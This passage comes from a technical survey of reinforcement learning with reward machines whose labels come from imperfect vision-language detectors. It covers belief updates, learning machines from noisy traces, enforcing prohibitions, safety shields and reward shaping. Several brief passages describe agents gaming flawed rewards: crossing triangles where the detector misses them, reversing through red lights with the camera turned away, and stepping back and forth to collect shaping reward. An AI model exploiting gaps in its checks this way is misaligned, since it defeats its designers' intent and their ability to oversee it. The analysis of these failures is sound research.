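Parac and Ardon illustrate this with the task "reach red" on GeoGrid. Their prior is that the agent stands on a random cell, which is empty with probability 58/64 and contains each of the six objects with probability 1/64. Labels such as "red" without a shape have probability zero, because every object has both a colour and a shape. All true-positive rates are 0.9 and all false-positive rates are 0.05.

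Suppose the detector reports {r} alone. Either the agent is on no red object and "red" is a false alarm, or it is on one and the detector missed the shape:

C[u_0, u_0, {r}] ≈ 58/64 · 0.05 · 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037

C[u_0, u_A, {r}] = 2/64 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.95³ ≈ 0.0024

The first line leaves out a tiny contribution from green and blue objects. Dividing by the sum puts 0.94 of the belief on the initial state, whereas Naive would have marked the task as complete. If the detector instead reports {r, c}, an empty cell could produce that report only through two false alarms at once. The two numbers then become about 0.002 and 0.011, which puts 0.84 of the belief on the accepting state.

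The probability of the accepting state stays low largely because the belief update uses the fact that colours and shapes go together. With the same error rates but only the proposition "red", a report of red would give the accepting state a probability of about 0.37 instead of 0.06.

For lasting facts, the prior depends on the machine state. Parac and Ardon add states to the machines for OGBench-Scene that record physical preconditions, such as whether the drawer is unlocked. While the drawer is locked, "drawer open" has probability zero, so a false report can't complete the task. Once it is unlocked but still closed, the prior probability that it opens at the next step is 0.005. The VLM has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 33% for this proposition, so one report of "open" moves only about 1.4% of the belief to the "open" state. Each further report multiplies the odds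 by about 2.7, and it takes five in a row before "open" becomes the likelier state. A poor detector can still be useful if the fact lasts long enough for many reports to accumulate.

Dividing by the total also removes one of IBU's defects, because a report that would be surprising in a machine state now counts against that state. In the coin example, the prior would specify that the coin always shows heads in u_1, so a reliable report of tails would move the belief back to u_0.

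Correlated errors remain a problem because the update assumes that the detector errs independently at each step, given the true labels. If one persistent misreading makes the detector report a lone "red" on ten successive frames, and the label prior stays the same, the belief in the initial state falls from 0.94 to about one half. This is the same failure as in the gold mine example, but it happens more slowly.

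### Paying rewards under uncertainty

Unlike the agents of Li and colleagues, RM-VLM's agents have no correct rewards to learn from, so the belief has to supply the reward too. For each machine state, Parac and Ardon track α_t[u], the total reward that the machine is expected to have paid so far if it is now in state u:

α_(t+1)[u′] = Σ_u B_t[u] · C[u, u′, L̃_t] · (α_t[u] + δ_r(u, u′)) / Σ_u B_t[u] · C[u, u′, L̃_t]

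The agent receives the change in the average of α under the belief:

reward = Σ_u B_(t+1)[u] · α_(t+1)[u] − Σ_u B_t[u] · α_t[u]

If reaching red gives a reward of 1, the lone "red" above gives 0.06 and "red and circle" gives 0.84. When later reports contradict an earlier one and the belief moves back, the agent loses the reward. When the belief is certain at every step, the formula gives exactly the machine's ordinary reward. Tracking α separately matters for tasks such as Loop, because the machine returns to u_0 after every lap, so its state alone doesn't determine how much reward it has given.

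### Tests with real and injected errors

Parac and Ardon trained agents offline with Naive, IBU and their own belief update, and with ground-truth labels for comparison. The choice made little difference on GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, because the detectors there are almost perfect, but it made a large difference on OGBench-Scene, where two of the five detectors are poor. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

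| Task | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM belief | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube in drawer, window open | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Agents using the belief perform as well as agents using ground-truth labels on three of the four tasks. Two of those tasks require an open window, the proposition with the least accurate detector, so an agent can succeed without accurate labels for individual frames. The exception is Close+Lock, the only task in which the agent has to recognise that the drawer and the window are closed.

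The table makes the update rule's contribution look larger than it is. Naive and IBU ran on machines without the added states for preconditions such as "unlocked", so the comparison changes both the machine and the update rule. IBU did no better than Naive on any of the four tasks, which suggests that probabilities are of little use here without information about what is physically possible.

The learning algorithm also matters. The figures above come from implicit Q-learning, a common method for offline training. When Parac and Ardon switched to flow Q-learning, a method designed for continuous movements, success on Close+Lock rose from 0.53 to 0.92 with the same VLM-based rewards. The labels evidently contained enough information for the task, but implicit Q-learning failed to use it. Flow Q-learning did worse on the two tasks with the cube, at 0.61 and 0.47.

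To control the amount of noise, Parac and Ardon returned to GeoGrid and the randomly flipped labels. They trained agents on the corrupted labels and flipped labels at the same rate during testing, but judged success by the true machine state. These are the success rates on Logic:

| Flip rate | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
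| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

IBU collapses at a flip rate of 2%, where Naive still succeeds more than half the time. Correlated errors can't be the cause, because these flips are independent. Parac and Ardon attribute the collapse to IBU's flat prior, which spreads the belief over the machine's states. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If the prior probability of "blue" is 50%, a report of "not blue" still leaves a 2% chance of blue. After 47 such reports, the estimated probability of having touched blue at least once is 61%, even if the agent never went near it. In the recordings, the agent stands on blue in only about 5% of frames. With that as the prior, each "not blue" leaves about a 0.1% chance of blue, and the estimated probability of having touched it within 47 steps stays near 5%.

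The test suits RM-VLM's belief well because it uses independent flips, the kind of error that the update assumes. A VLM's errors on real images fit that assumption less well. The update also depends on measured true- and false-positive rates, which require some ground-truth labels.

Rough estimates of these rates may be good enough, but on the Logic task, at least, it was safer to underestimate the flip rate than to overestimate it. Assuming half the true rate did not lower success at flip rates of either 2% or 5%. Assuming twice the true rate lowered success by only 0.02 at a flip rate of 2%, but at 5% success fell from 0.52 to zero because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

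### Learning the machine from noisy traces

The methods so far assume that the reward machine is supplied in advance. Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, learns the machine from noisy labels while the agent learns its policy. However, it assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded or failed, for instance because a person is supervising.

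Prob-IRM first converts each sensor reading into a probability with Bayes' rule. For a detection, the result is the precision defined in the previous section. For example, if 2 of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee, the probability of coffee after a detection is only about 0.65. A noisy trace is the sequence of these probabilities over an episode.

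The program that learns the machine needs ordinary traces, so Prob-IRM draws ten from each noisy trace. In each draw, every proposition comes out true or false at random according to its probability, so a coffee detection at 0.65 appears in six or seven of the ten on average. Prob-IRM then removes empty labels and immediate repetitions. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, searches for a machine that accepts the successful traces, rejects the failed ones and leaves the unfinished ones undecided. It minimises

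size of the machine + penalties for the traces it gets wrong

The penalty for leaving a trace unexplained rises with how often it appears in the draws, so the program can dismiss a rare trace as noise instead of adding a state to explain it. A rare trace can also be real, because a policy that has learned one good route will seldom record any other. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from the current machine to keep valid alternatives from disappearing.

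Prob-IRM compares the belief at the end of each episode with the known outcome. If the belief gives the actual outcome a low probability too often, Prob-IRM searches for a new machine. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better, and the policy starts afresh after each replacement. Between searches, Prob-IRM updates its belief in essentially the same way as IBU. The reward is the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting state.

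Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on an office grid, with tasks such as fetching coffee and visiting four locations in order, and in a continuous world where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task of collecting coffee and mail in either order, where both of those sensors were. At the highest noise level, a detection was right 80% of the time. Prob-IRM came close to agents with a handcrafted machine on nearly every task, although it usually took longer because it had to find the machine first. It did worse on the four-location task at the highest noise level, which the researchers attribute to one difficult set of maps.

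ISA, an earlier method that learns reward machines but assumes correct labels, solved all three office tasks without noise and did worse with noise. It failed on the longest ball task even without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this failure to their training setup, which gave ISA so many examples at once that its search ran out of time, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of noise. Recurrent PPO failed on all the office tasks and the longest ball task, and it learned the two shorter ball tasks more slowly than Prob-IRM.

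When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine has an edge that goes directly from the initial state to success when a cell contains both coffee and the office. At every step, noise in the two sensors moves a little belief along this edge, and the episode ends once half the belief is on final states. In the learned machine, this belief builds up more slowly, so fewer episodes end too early. A machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels.

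Detection errors do more harm as tasks get longer. With detections at 80%, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. If each required detection has a probability of 0.8, a randomly drawn trace contains all of them 51% of the time for three locations and 33% for five, before counting false detections. Longer tasks therefore give the program fewer clean examples of success to learn from.

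None of these experiments used images. The agent knew its own position, and most of the experiments used simulated sensors with fixed error rates. In one variant, Parac and colleagues replaced the sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These classifiers were much worse at detecting the office and the decorations than at detecting coffee or mail. Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the handcrafted machine, and neither solved the coffee task reliably.

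## Enforcing "never do X" with imperfect detectors

An agent has to respect a prohibition at every step, whereas it only has to reach a goal once. In GeoGrid's Safety task, the agent must visit red, blue and green while avoiding triangles. A false report of "green" has no effect until the machine has recorded red and blue, but a false report of "triangle" moves the machine from any working state to the rejecting state, and the agent cannot undo this.

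Missed detections also have different consequences for goals and prohibitions. If the detector misses a visit to the red circle, the agent can step onto it again. If it misses a step onto a triangle, the reward machine continues as before and the agent can still collect the full reward, so training reinforces the route across the triangle.

### How false alarms accumulate

Let f be the detector's false-positive rate per step, and suppose its errors are independent. The probability that the machine rejects a blameless episode of n steps is

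1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At f = 0.5% and n = 100, this comes to 39%. Getting it below 1% would require a detector that raises at most about one false alarm in 10,000 steps.

When violations are rare, most rejections are wrong, as with reports of any rare proposition. If 50 out of 1,000 such episodes contain a violation that lasts one step, and the detector catches 90% of violations, almost nine in ten rejections are wrong. Requiring two reports in a row would cut false rejections to about 0.25% of episodes without a violation. But it would also miss nearly every violation that lasts a single step, such as walking across a triangle.

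Correlated errors cause fewer episodes to be wrongly rejected but make missed violations more likely. If every error lasts five steps, 100 steps contain only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and the machine rejects 9.5% of episodes without a violation instead of 39%. False alarms are as frequent as before but fall in fewer episodes. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and independent errors would miss all five steps of a five-step violation once in 100,000 times. If it makes the same judgement at all five steps, it misses the violation one time in ten.

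A policy can also learn where the correlated errors are, because a network that labels one image at a time repeats its mistake whenever that image recurs. If the network misses a triangle in one layout, the agent isn't penalised for crossing it there and will do so whenever that saves time. A false detection in an empty cell is usually a much smaller problem, because the agent just learns to walk around the cell.

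### The Safety task with real and injected errors

With the VLM's labels, Parac and Ardon's agents succeeded in 95% of Safety episodes on GeoGrid, the same as with ground-truth labels. Even agents with the Naive tracker reached 95%. This is better than the arithmetic above might suggest, since the VLM's false-positive rate for "triangle" is about 0.4%. If errors were independent, that rate would reject about 18% of average-length episodes that contained no violation. Occasional errors probably average out in training, and at test time the labels come from the distilled network, which is almost perfect on this grid.

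The randomly flipped labels from the previous section are a harder test. The second column shows how often flips put the Naive tracker in a wrong machine state, and the others show success rates.

| Flip rate | Wrong state under Naive | Naive | IBU | RM-VLM belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% of episodes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
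| 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The belief helps because a triangle always has a colour. At a flip rate of 5%, with the prior from the "reach red" example, a report of "triangle" with no colour moves only about 5% of the belief to the rejecting state, whereas Naive would have ended the episode. A report of "green" and "triangle" together moves about 86%. IBU does better on Safety than on the Logic task, where it fell to zero at a flip rate of 2%. Safety needs three visits instead of six, so belief probably has less time to accumulate in wrong states.

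These success rates don't show how often the agent violated the prohibition, because an episode fails either if the agent steps on a triangle or if it never reaches green. A score of 0.79 could mean violations in anywhere from almost no episodes to 21% of them. When evaluating a prohibition, that difference matters more than the score.

In MiniWorld-Pickup's Safety task, where the agent has to pick up three balls in order and never a box, the success rate was 0.56 with the VLM's labels and 0.58 with ground-truth labels, so better detectors would hardly help. The ban on boxes doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Any pickup out of turn leads to the rejecting state in this domain, so the machines for Safety and Sequence have the same shape, yet agents reached 0.74 on Sequence. The gap must come from the recordings or from what the policy can learn from a limited view.

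### What a violation costs the agent

The simplest rejecting state ends the episode without reward, so an agent that violates the rule loses only the reward it could still have received. An untrained agent that rarely finishes the task loses almost nothing. If the designer also adds a small penalty per step to encourage speed, such an agent even gains by stepping on a triangle immediately, because ending the episode stops the penalties.

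A penalty makes violations more expensive, but an agent that maximises expected return will still accept some risk. Suppose the agent has visited red and blue and can reach green by two routes. The detour takes 30 steps and is safe. The shortcut takes 10 steps between triangles, and because the agent sometimes slips, it steps on one in 5% of attempts, halfway along. With a reward of 1 at green, γ = 0.99 and a penalty P for a violation, the expected returns are

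detour: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

shortcut: 0.95 · 0.99¹⁰ − 0.05 · 0.99⁵ · P ≈ 0.86 − 0.048 P

The optimal policy takes the shortcut unless the penalty P exceeds about 2.5. The penalty of 1 in the hand-built Safety machine from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* would be too small here, since the shortcut would still return 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the safe route. If the detector catches only 80% of violations, P must exceed about 3.4, because the agent is penalized less often and sometimes collects the reward after a violation.

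False alarms harm this scheme more than misses do. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step, the machine rejects 14% of detours, though none of them breaks the rule. It rejects just under 10% of shortcuts, even if it catches every real violation, because the shortcut takes fewer steps and so gives fewer chances for a false alarm. No penalty can then make the detour the better choice, and raising the penalty increases the shortcut's advantage. In this example, a penalty can work only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%.

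Constrained reinforcement learning keeps violations out of the reward. The agent maximises the expected reward J_R subject to a limit d on the expected cost J_C, where each violation adds to the cost. A common method, the Lagrangian approach, maximises

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training, raising it while the measured cost is above d and lowering it otherwise. The multiplier acts as a penalty that the designer does not have to guess.

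The limit holds only on average. If the designer allows violations in 1% of episodes, the agent in the example may take the shortcut one time in five. The measured violation rate also includes false alarms. With the 0.5% detector, even an agent that always takes the detour appears to violate the rule in 14% of episodes, so no policy can meet the limit and λ keeps rising.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with temporal logic. It translates each rule into an automaton that emits a cost when the agent breaks the rule. The theory assumes the labels are correct. In one experiment, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The two versions of the method hit a wall at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for the same learning algorithm without constraints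 and 12.0% for a version with a shield, which filters actions. With three training runs per method, the smaller differences are within the noise. Hitting a wall also doesn't break the temporal rules, so these rates don't measure whether the agents obeyed them.

One of their example formulas shows how easily a prohibition can go wrong before any detector is involved. They express a traffic rule as

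□(intersection → ◇green)

which requires a green light at some point after the car enters the intersection. A car that runs a red light satisfies it as soon as the light changes. To forbid entering on red, the formula has to require green at the moment of entry, without the "eventually".

### Warnings before the violation

Penalties, constraints and rejecting states all take effect after the agent has broken the rule. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) proposes using a VLM to warn earlier, by comparing each image with a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether such CLIP scores rise before a collision. In a simulated car race, they found no rise in the 40 steps beforehand.

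The same scores had mixed effects on training in a driving simulator, which still supplied the collision costs itself. Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit. Adding the CLIP scores lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest setting but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest. Part of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. CLIP is an old model, and a newer VLM that reasons about several frames might give better warnings.

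### Blocking actions before they happen

A shield prevents violations by removing dangerous actions from the agent's choices. Unlike a rejecting state, it needs a model of what each action does. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most shields assume this model is known. It instead estimates the model from samples and builds shields that satisfy an LTL rule with a required probability, even under the worst model that fits the samples. An agent with a camera also does not know which state it is in.

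Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start from a shield for an agent that knows its state. This shield allows an action only if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, given the safest behaviour afterwards, is at most p. They prove that an agent that starts safely and always has an allowed action reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most

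1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the false-alarm formula applied to accumulating risk instead of errors. At p = 10%, the strictest value tested, the bound on risk over 30 steps is 96%, which guarantees very little.

To allow for perception errors, Scarbro and colleagues replace the detector's single answer with a set of possible states. Conformal prediction uses correctly labelled images to choose sets that contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. They tested it on a simulated robot that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Higher confidence produced larger sets and fewer failures, but the agent more often got stuck with no allowed action, which is the shield's equivalent of a false alarm. The 95% guarantee also assumes that the labelled images resemble those the agent sees, and the shield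 changes which images those are by changing where the agent goes. They leave a safety guarantee for the whole system to future work.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) give such a guarantee in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, for systems with a finite number of states and known effects of actions. They use labelled data to calculate a range for each of the detector's error rates. The shield keeps track of all beliefs about the current state that are consistent with these ranges and the observations so far. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is safe is at least β under every one of these beliefs. In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states, and the probability of that state could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the action because the probability that it is safe could be as low as 0.54.

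If an allowed action keeps a safe agent safe with probability γ′, the guarantee for H steps is (βγ′)ᴴ, provided the ranges contain the true error rates. Even with γ′ = 1 and β = 0.95, the guarantee is only 36% after 20 steps.

In practice the shields did better than that, but not well. TaxiNet is the taxiway task with error rates from real perception data, and Obstacle is a grid on which 50 states produce only three different observations. The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave the fewest failures, with 200 runs per entry.

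| Shield uses | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| A single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| A sample of consistent beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| All consistent beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The full method safely completed about half of the TaxiNet runs and 14% of the Obstacle runs. On Obstacle, using a single belief completed 32% of runs but failed more often. The right choice depends on whether stopping is acceptable. Getting stuck in most runs may be acceptable for a robot that can halt and call a person, but not for an aircraft in flight.

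A shield can also make dangerous actions less likely instead of forbidding them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes probabilistic logic shields, in which a neural network can supply the probability of each fact and a logic program works out how likely each action is to be safe. The new policy π⁺ multiplies the old probability of each action by this number and rescales:

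π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_a′ P(safe | s, a′) · π(a′ | s)

Suppose the policy drives forward with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, and driving forward is safe with probability 0.5. The shield lowers the probability of driving forward only to 0.82. This shield never leaves the agent stuck, but if the policy gives a dangerous action a very high probability, the agent will usually still take it. Because the formula is differentiable, training can adjust the policy to the shield.

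### Violations out of view

A detector's true-positive rate usually covers only violations that appear in the image. If the camera shows 70% of violations and the detector catches 95% of those, the reward machine records about two thirds of all violations. The 70% depends on where the agent points its camera. Li and colleagues' agent reversed through red lights with its camera facing away from the lights.

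One remedy is to rewrite the rule so that the agent must detect that an action is allowed before taking it. Under the rule "never enter the intersection while the light is red", an agent that enters without looking appears to obey, because the detector never reports red. Under "enter only after seeing a green light", the same agent breaks the rule. A missed detection now causes a false alarm instead of an unrecorded violation. False alarms are the better error when violations are serious, but they can stop the agent from acting at all.

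Scarbro and Mangal's fourth test is an extreme example of this. The agent has to avoid hitting obstacles and running out of fuel, but its observations don't show whether a crash is imminent or any fuel is left. At its safest setting, the shield that used a sample of consistent beliefs prevented every failure, but the agent got stuck in every run. With the shield that used only the current observation, set to a low threshold, the agent completed about 97% of runs safely. Tracking uncertainty therefore can't replace the information that a fuel gauge or a second camera would provide.

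### Harms that no proposition names

Better cameras don't help if the reward machine has no proposition for a harm, such as the broken vase in the earlier example. Parac and Ardon deliberately keep the set of propositions narrow. They tell the language model that writes them to include only those needed to represent the tasks, so a vase that no instruction mentions has no detector.

A designer could add prohibitions that apply to every task, but each one adds false alarms. Ten prohibitions, each with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step and independent errors, would reject more than 99% of 100-step episodes that contain no violation. To keep false rejections below 1%, each detector could raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 steps. A single broad proposition such as "something has been damaged" avoids the long list, but it requires the VLM to make the kind of open-ended judgement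 that separate propositions were meant to replace.

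## Rewarding progress between two events

The reward machine for GeoGrid's Sequence task gives no reward until the agent reaches the last of three triangles. Until the agent completes the sequence once, every policy it tries earns zero, so it can't learn which ones are better. For *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of 100 random steps each on GeoGrid. About 4% completed Sequence, and almost none completed Logic. The problem is worse for a robot arm, because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box.

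The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer, but the agent can easily exploit a carelessly designed reward. If every step towards the red triangle earns 0.1 and steps away carry no penalty, the agent can collect reward forever by stepping back and forth.

### Shaping that preserves the optimal policy

Potential-based shaping prevents this by charging for steps in the wrong direction. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number that should rise as the agent approaches its goal. For a move from s to s′ with original reward r, the agent receives

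r′ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As Toro Icarte and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change preserves the set of optimal policies for any potential function.

The proof works because the added rewards cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

since every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent's actions cannot change its starting state. Stepping from a to b and back adds (γ² − 1) Φ(a), a small loss whenever the potential is positive.

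The conditions for this result are easy to break in practice. The potential must be zero in final states, because a rejecting state with a potential of 0.9 would reward the agent for failing. Similarly, an agent stopped halfway by a time limit keeps the credit for its progress unless the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as an interruption rather than the end of the episode. The shaping term must use the same discount as the training. The potential must also depend only on the state, which here means the pair of environment state and machine state. If the policy receives a belief over machine states instead, the potential can depend on that belief.

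Even when these conditions hold, shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the optimal policy, and a poor potential can still slow learning. Shaping also preserves errors in the original reward, so if a missed detection makes a route across a triangle optimal, that route stays optimal.

### Values computed on the machine alone

The reward machine itself can supply a potential. Camacho and colleagues' method treats each edge of the machine as an action that always succeeds and computes how much reward the agent can expect from each machine state. In Parac and Ardon's version, the value of a machine state u is

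v(u) = max γ_RM · (r + v(u′))

where the maximum is over the edges that leave u, r is the reward on the edge, and u′ is the state it leads to. Final states have the value 0. The calculation starts with zeros everywhere and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

For Sequence, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ_RM = 0.9, the values are

- v(u_2) = 0.9 · 1 = 0.9
- v(u_1) = 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81
- v(u_0) = 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729

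The machine's discount γ_RM is lower than the agent's discount of 0.99 because the agent needs many steps to cross one edge. If both were 0.99, the three values would lie between 0.97 and 0.99, too close together to give much information about progress.

With these values as the potential, reaching the red triangle earns 0.99 · 0.81 − 0.729 ≈ 0.073. Reaching green then earns 0.081, and reaching blue earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Every step that leaves the machine in u_0 gives a reward of about −0.007, which also encourages the agent to hurry. In Loop, where the machine returns to its start after each lap, the same calculation gives values of about 2.69, 2.99 and 3.32. Using these as the potential changes the three rewards of a lap from 0, 0 and 1 to roughly 0.27, 0.30 and 0.34.

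This shaping needs no training and no images beyond those the detector already uses, and it can greatly increase returns. In Li, Klassen and colleagues' experiments, agents without shaping had an average return of 0.23 on GeoGrid's Safety task, where the best possible return is 1. Shaping with values computed on the reward machine alone raised the average to 0.97.

However, this potential changes only when the machine changes state. It gives the agent no guidance toward the first triangle, because u_0 has the same value whether that triangle is two cells away or twelve.

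### Progress towards the next edge

To fill this gap, one can estimate how close the agent is to satisfying the condition on an edge. For each proposition p, let V_p(s) be the value of a small task that starts in s and ends with a reward of 1 as soon as p is true. If the agent needs k steps, V_p(s) = γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.99 for one step and about 0.90 for ten. The negation "not p" has its own value function, defined in the same way. GeoGrid has five propositions, so ten such functions are enough for every task on the grid.

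Edge conditions usually combine several propositions. Li, Klassen and colleagues borrow two rules from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth between 0 and 1:

V_(φ∧ψ)(s) = min(V_φ(s), V_ψ(s))

V_(φ∨ψ)(s) = max(V_φ(s), V_ψ(s))

RM-VLM uses the same rules, but its values for single propositions come from GVL, the method in which a VLM estimates progress for shuffled frames. Parac and Ardon prompt GVL for progress towards one proposition at a time. They then merge the result with the machine's values:

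V(s, u) = max [ (1 − V_φ(s)) · v(u) + V_φ(s) · (r + γ v(u′)) ]

The maximum is again over the edges that leave u, and φ is the condition on the edge. The formula gives v(u) with no progress, and the reward on the edge plus the discounted value of the next machine state with full progress. If the agent has a belief over machine states, the potential is the average of V(s, u) under that belief.

Suppose the agent is in u_0 of the Sequence machine, whose only edge requires r ∧ t. GVL estimates progress towards a red object at 60% and towards a triangle at 50%. The minimum is 0.5, so

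V(s, u_0) = 0.5 · 0.729 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.99 · 0.81) ≈ 0.765

The table shows the shaping reward for three possible next steps.

| Minimum after the step | V after the step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.773 | −0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | −0.0077 |
| 0.4 | 0.758 | −0.0149 |

Even the step in the right direction earns a slightly negative reward, because the discount removes 1% of a potential near 0.77 at every step. In principle this is harmless, since the agent only has to learn that this step is better than the other two.

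In practice, Li, Klassen and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which they found worked significantly better in all cases. This loses the guarantee, because it adds an extra reward of (1 − γ) Φ at every step, so the agent receives a little reward for staying wherever the potential is high.

### Why the minimum is too optimistic

Suppose the agent stands between the red circle and the blue triangle, one step from each, while the red triangle is ten steps away. "Red" and "triangle" both have a value of 0.99, so taking the minimum gives an estimate of 0.99 for r ∧ t. The correct value is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. As the agent moves toward the red triangle, it gets farther from both nearby objects, so the estimate falls and the agent loses reward for moving in the right direction.

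The minimum can overestimate progress toward making two conditions true together, but it never underestimates it. Any path that makes both true together also makes each one true by that moment, so neither condition alone can be harder to reach than both together. The extreme case is when the two conditions exclude each other. For example, no cell is both red and green, yet the minimum can still be close to 1.

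Prohibitions are especially awkward to handle. The first edge of the Safety machine requires r ∧ ¬t, a red object that is not a triangle. Next to the red triangle, "red" is one step away and "not a triangle" is already true, so the minimum is as high as it would be next to the red circle. The potential therefore encourages the agent to approach an object it must not touch. The optimal policy still avoids the triangle, but the agent has to learn this from the penalty, despite the shaping reward. A designer could remove the problem here by making "on the red circle" a single proposition, but this would require more detectors.

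The maximum has the opposite, milder bias. If pressing a button once lights one of two lamps at random, each lamp alone has a value of about one half, so the maximum also gives about one half for "lamp A or lamp B". The correct value is close to 1 because one of the lamps is certain to light up.

Both rules also leave out the machine's other edges. In the Logic task, the value for reaching red is based on the best route to red, even if that route crosses a blue object and ends the episode.

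### Ground-Compose-Reinforce

Li, Klassen and colleagues tested this kind of shaping with a detector and value functions trained on labelled recordings. On GeoGrid they used the 5,000 random episodes mentioned above, with new object positions in each. Their second environment, DrawerWorld, has a simulated robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes. They steered the robot by hand for 350 episodes, opening drawers and moving boxes but never deliberately handling more than one box per episode. A hand-written function supplied the correct labels. The agent's input in DrawerWorld was a list of 78 numbers for the positions of the objects and the gripper, so these results don't show how well the method would work with camera images.

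One neural network learned to predict which propositions hold. A second learned the value of making each proposition true and of making it false. On GeoGrid, the second network was trained with offline Q-learning. In DrawerWorld, it learned to predict the discounted reward that followed each recorded state. This worked better than a more advanced offline method, probably because there was so little data. Training on the recordings took at most 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

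The agents then trained for 2.5 to 20 million steps per task, using only the rewards from the detector and the machine. The table compares their average true return over five training runs with the average in the recordings.

| Task | Recordings | No shaping | Full shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.04 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.04 | 4.68 | 5.36 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
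| GeoGrid: Safety | −0.84 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| DrawerWorld: hold the red box up for as long as possible | 41.7 | 0 | 1,538 |
| DrawerWorld: reveal the green box if it is in a closed drawer, then lift it | 0.22 | 0 | 0.61 |

On a third DrawerWorld task, agents with full shaping learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in that order, a sequence that no recording showed. When the shaping potential used values computed on the machine alone, agents earned no reward on any of the three DrawerWorld tasks. This potential changes only after the agent lifts a box or opens a drawer, and random movements rarely do either. On GeoGrid, the machine's values had already brought Safety to 0.97, so progress estimates could add little.

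Li, Klassen and colleagues also trained a network to predict each task's reward from the history of observations, without propositions or a reward machine. Agents trained on its rewards never averaged a positive return on any task. On GeoGrid the network predicted almost no reward for most episodes, and in DrawerWorld it predicted large rewards for behaviour that earned no actual reward. The network was at a disadvantage because the recordings contained few or no completed tasks. The method with separate propositions needs only examples of each proposition, which are much easier to collect.

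### Progress estimates from a VLM

Parac and Ardon tested whether GVL can replace the learned value functions, which need labels for training. They trained offline agents on GeoGrid with four versions of the reward: the machine's own reward alone, and that reward with shaping from the machine's values, from GVL's progress estimates, or from correct progress estimates.

Shaping with the machine's values made learning faster than the machine's reward alone. Accurate GVL estimates could speed up early learning further, but noise in the estimates could lower final success, as it did on Sequence. On Logic and Safety, progress estimates did not bring the same benefit, which Parac and Ardon attribute to the minimum rule.

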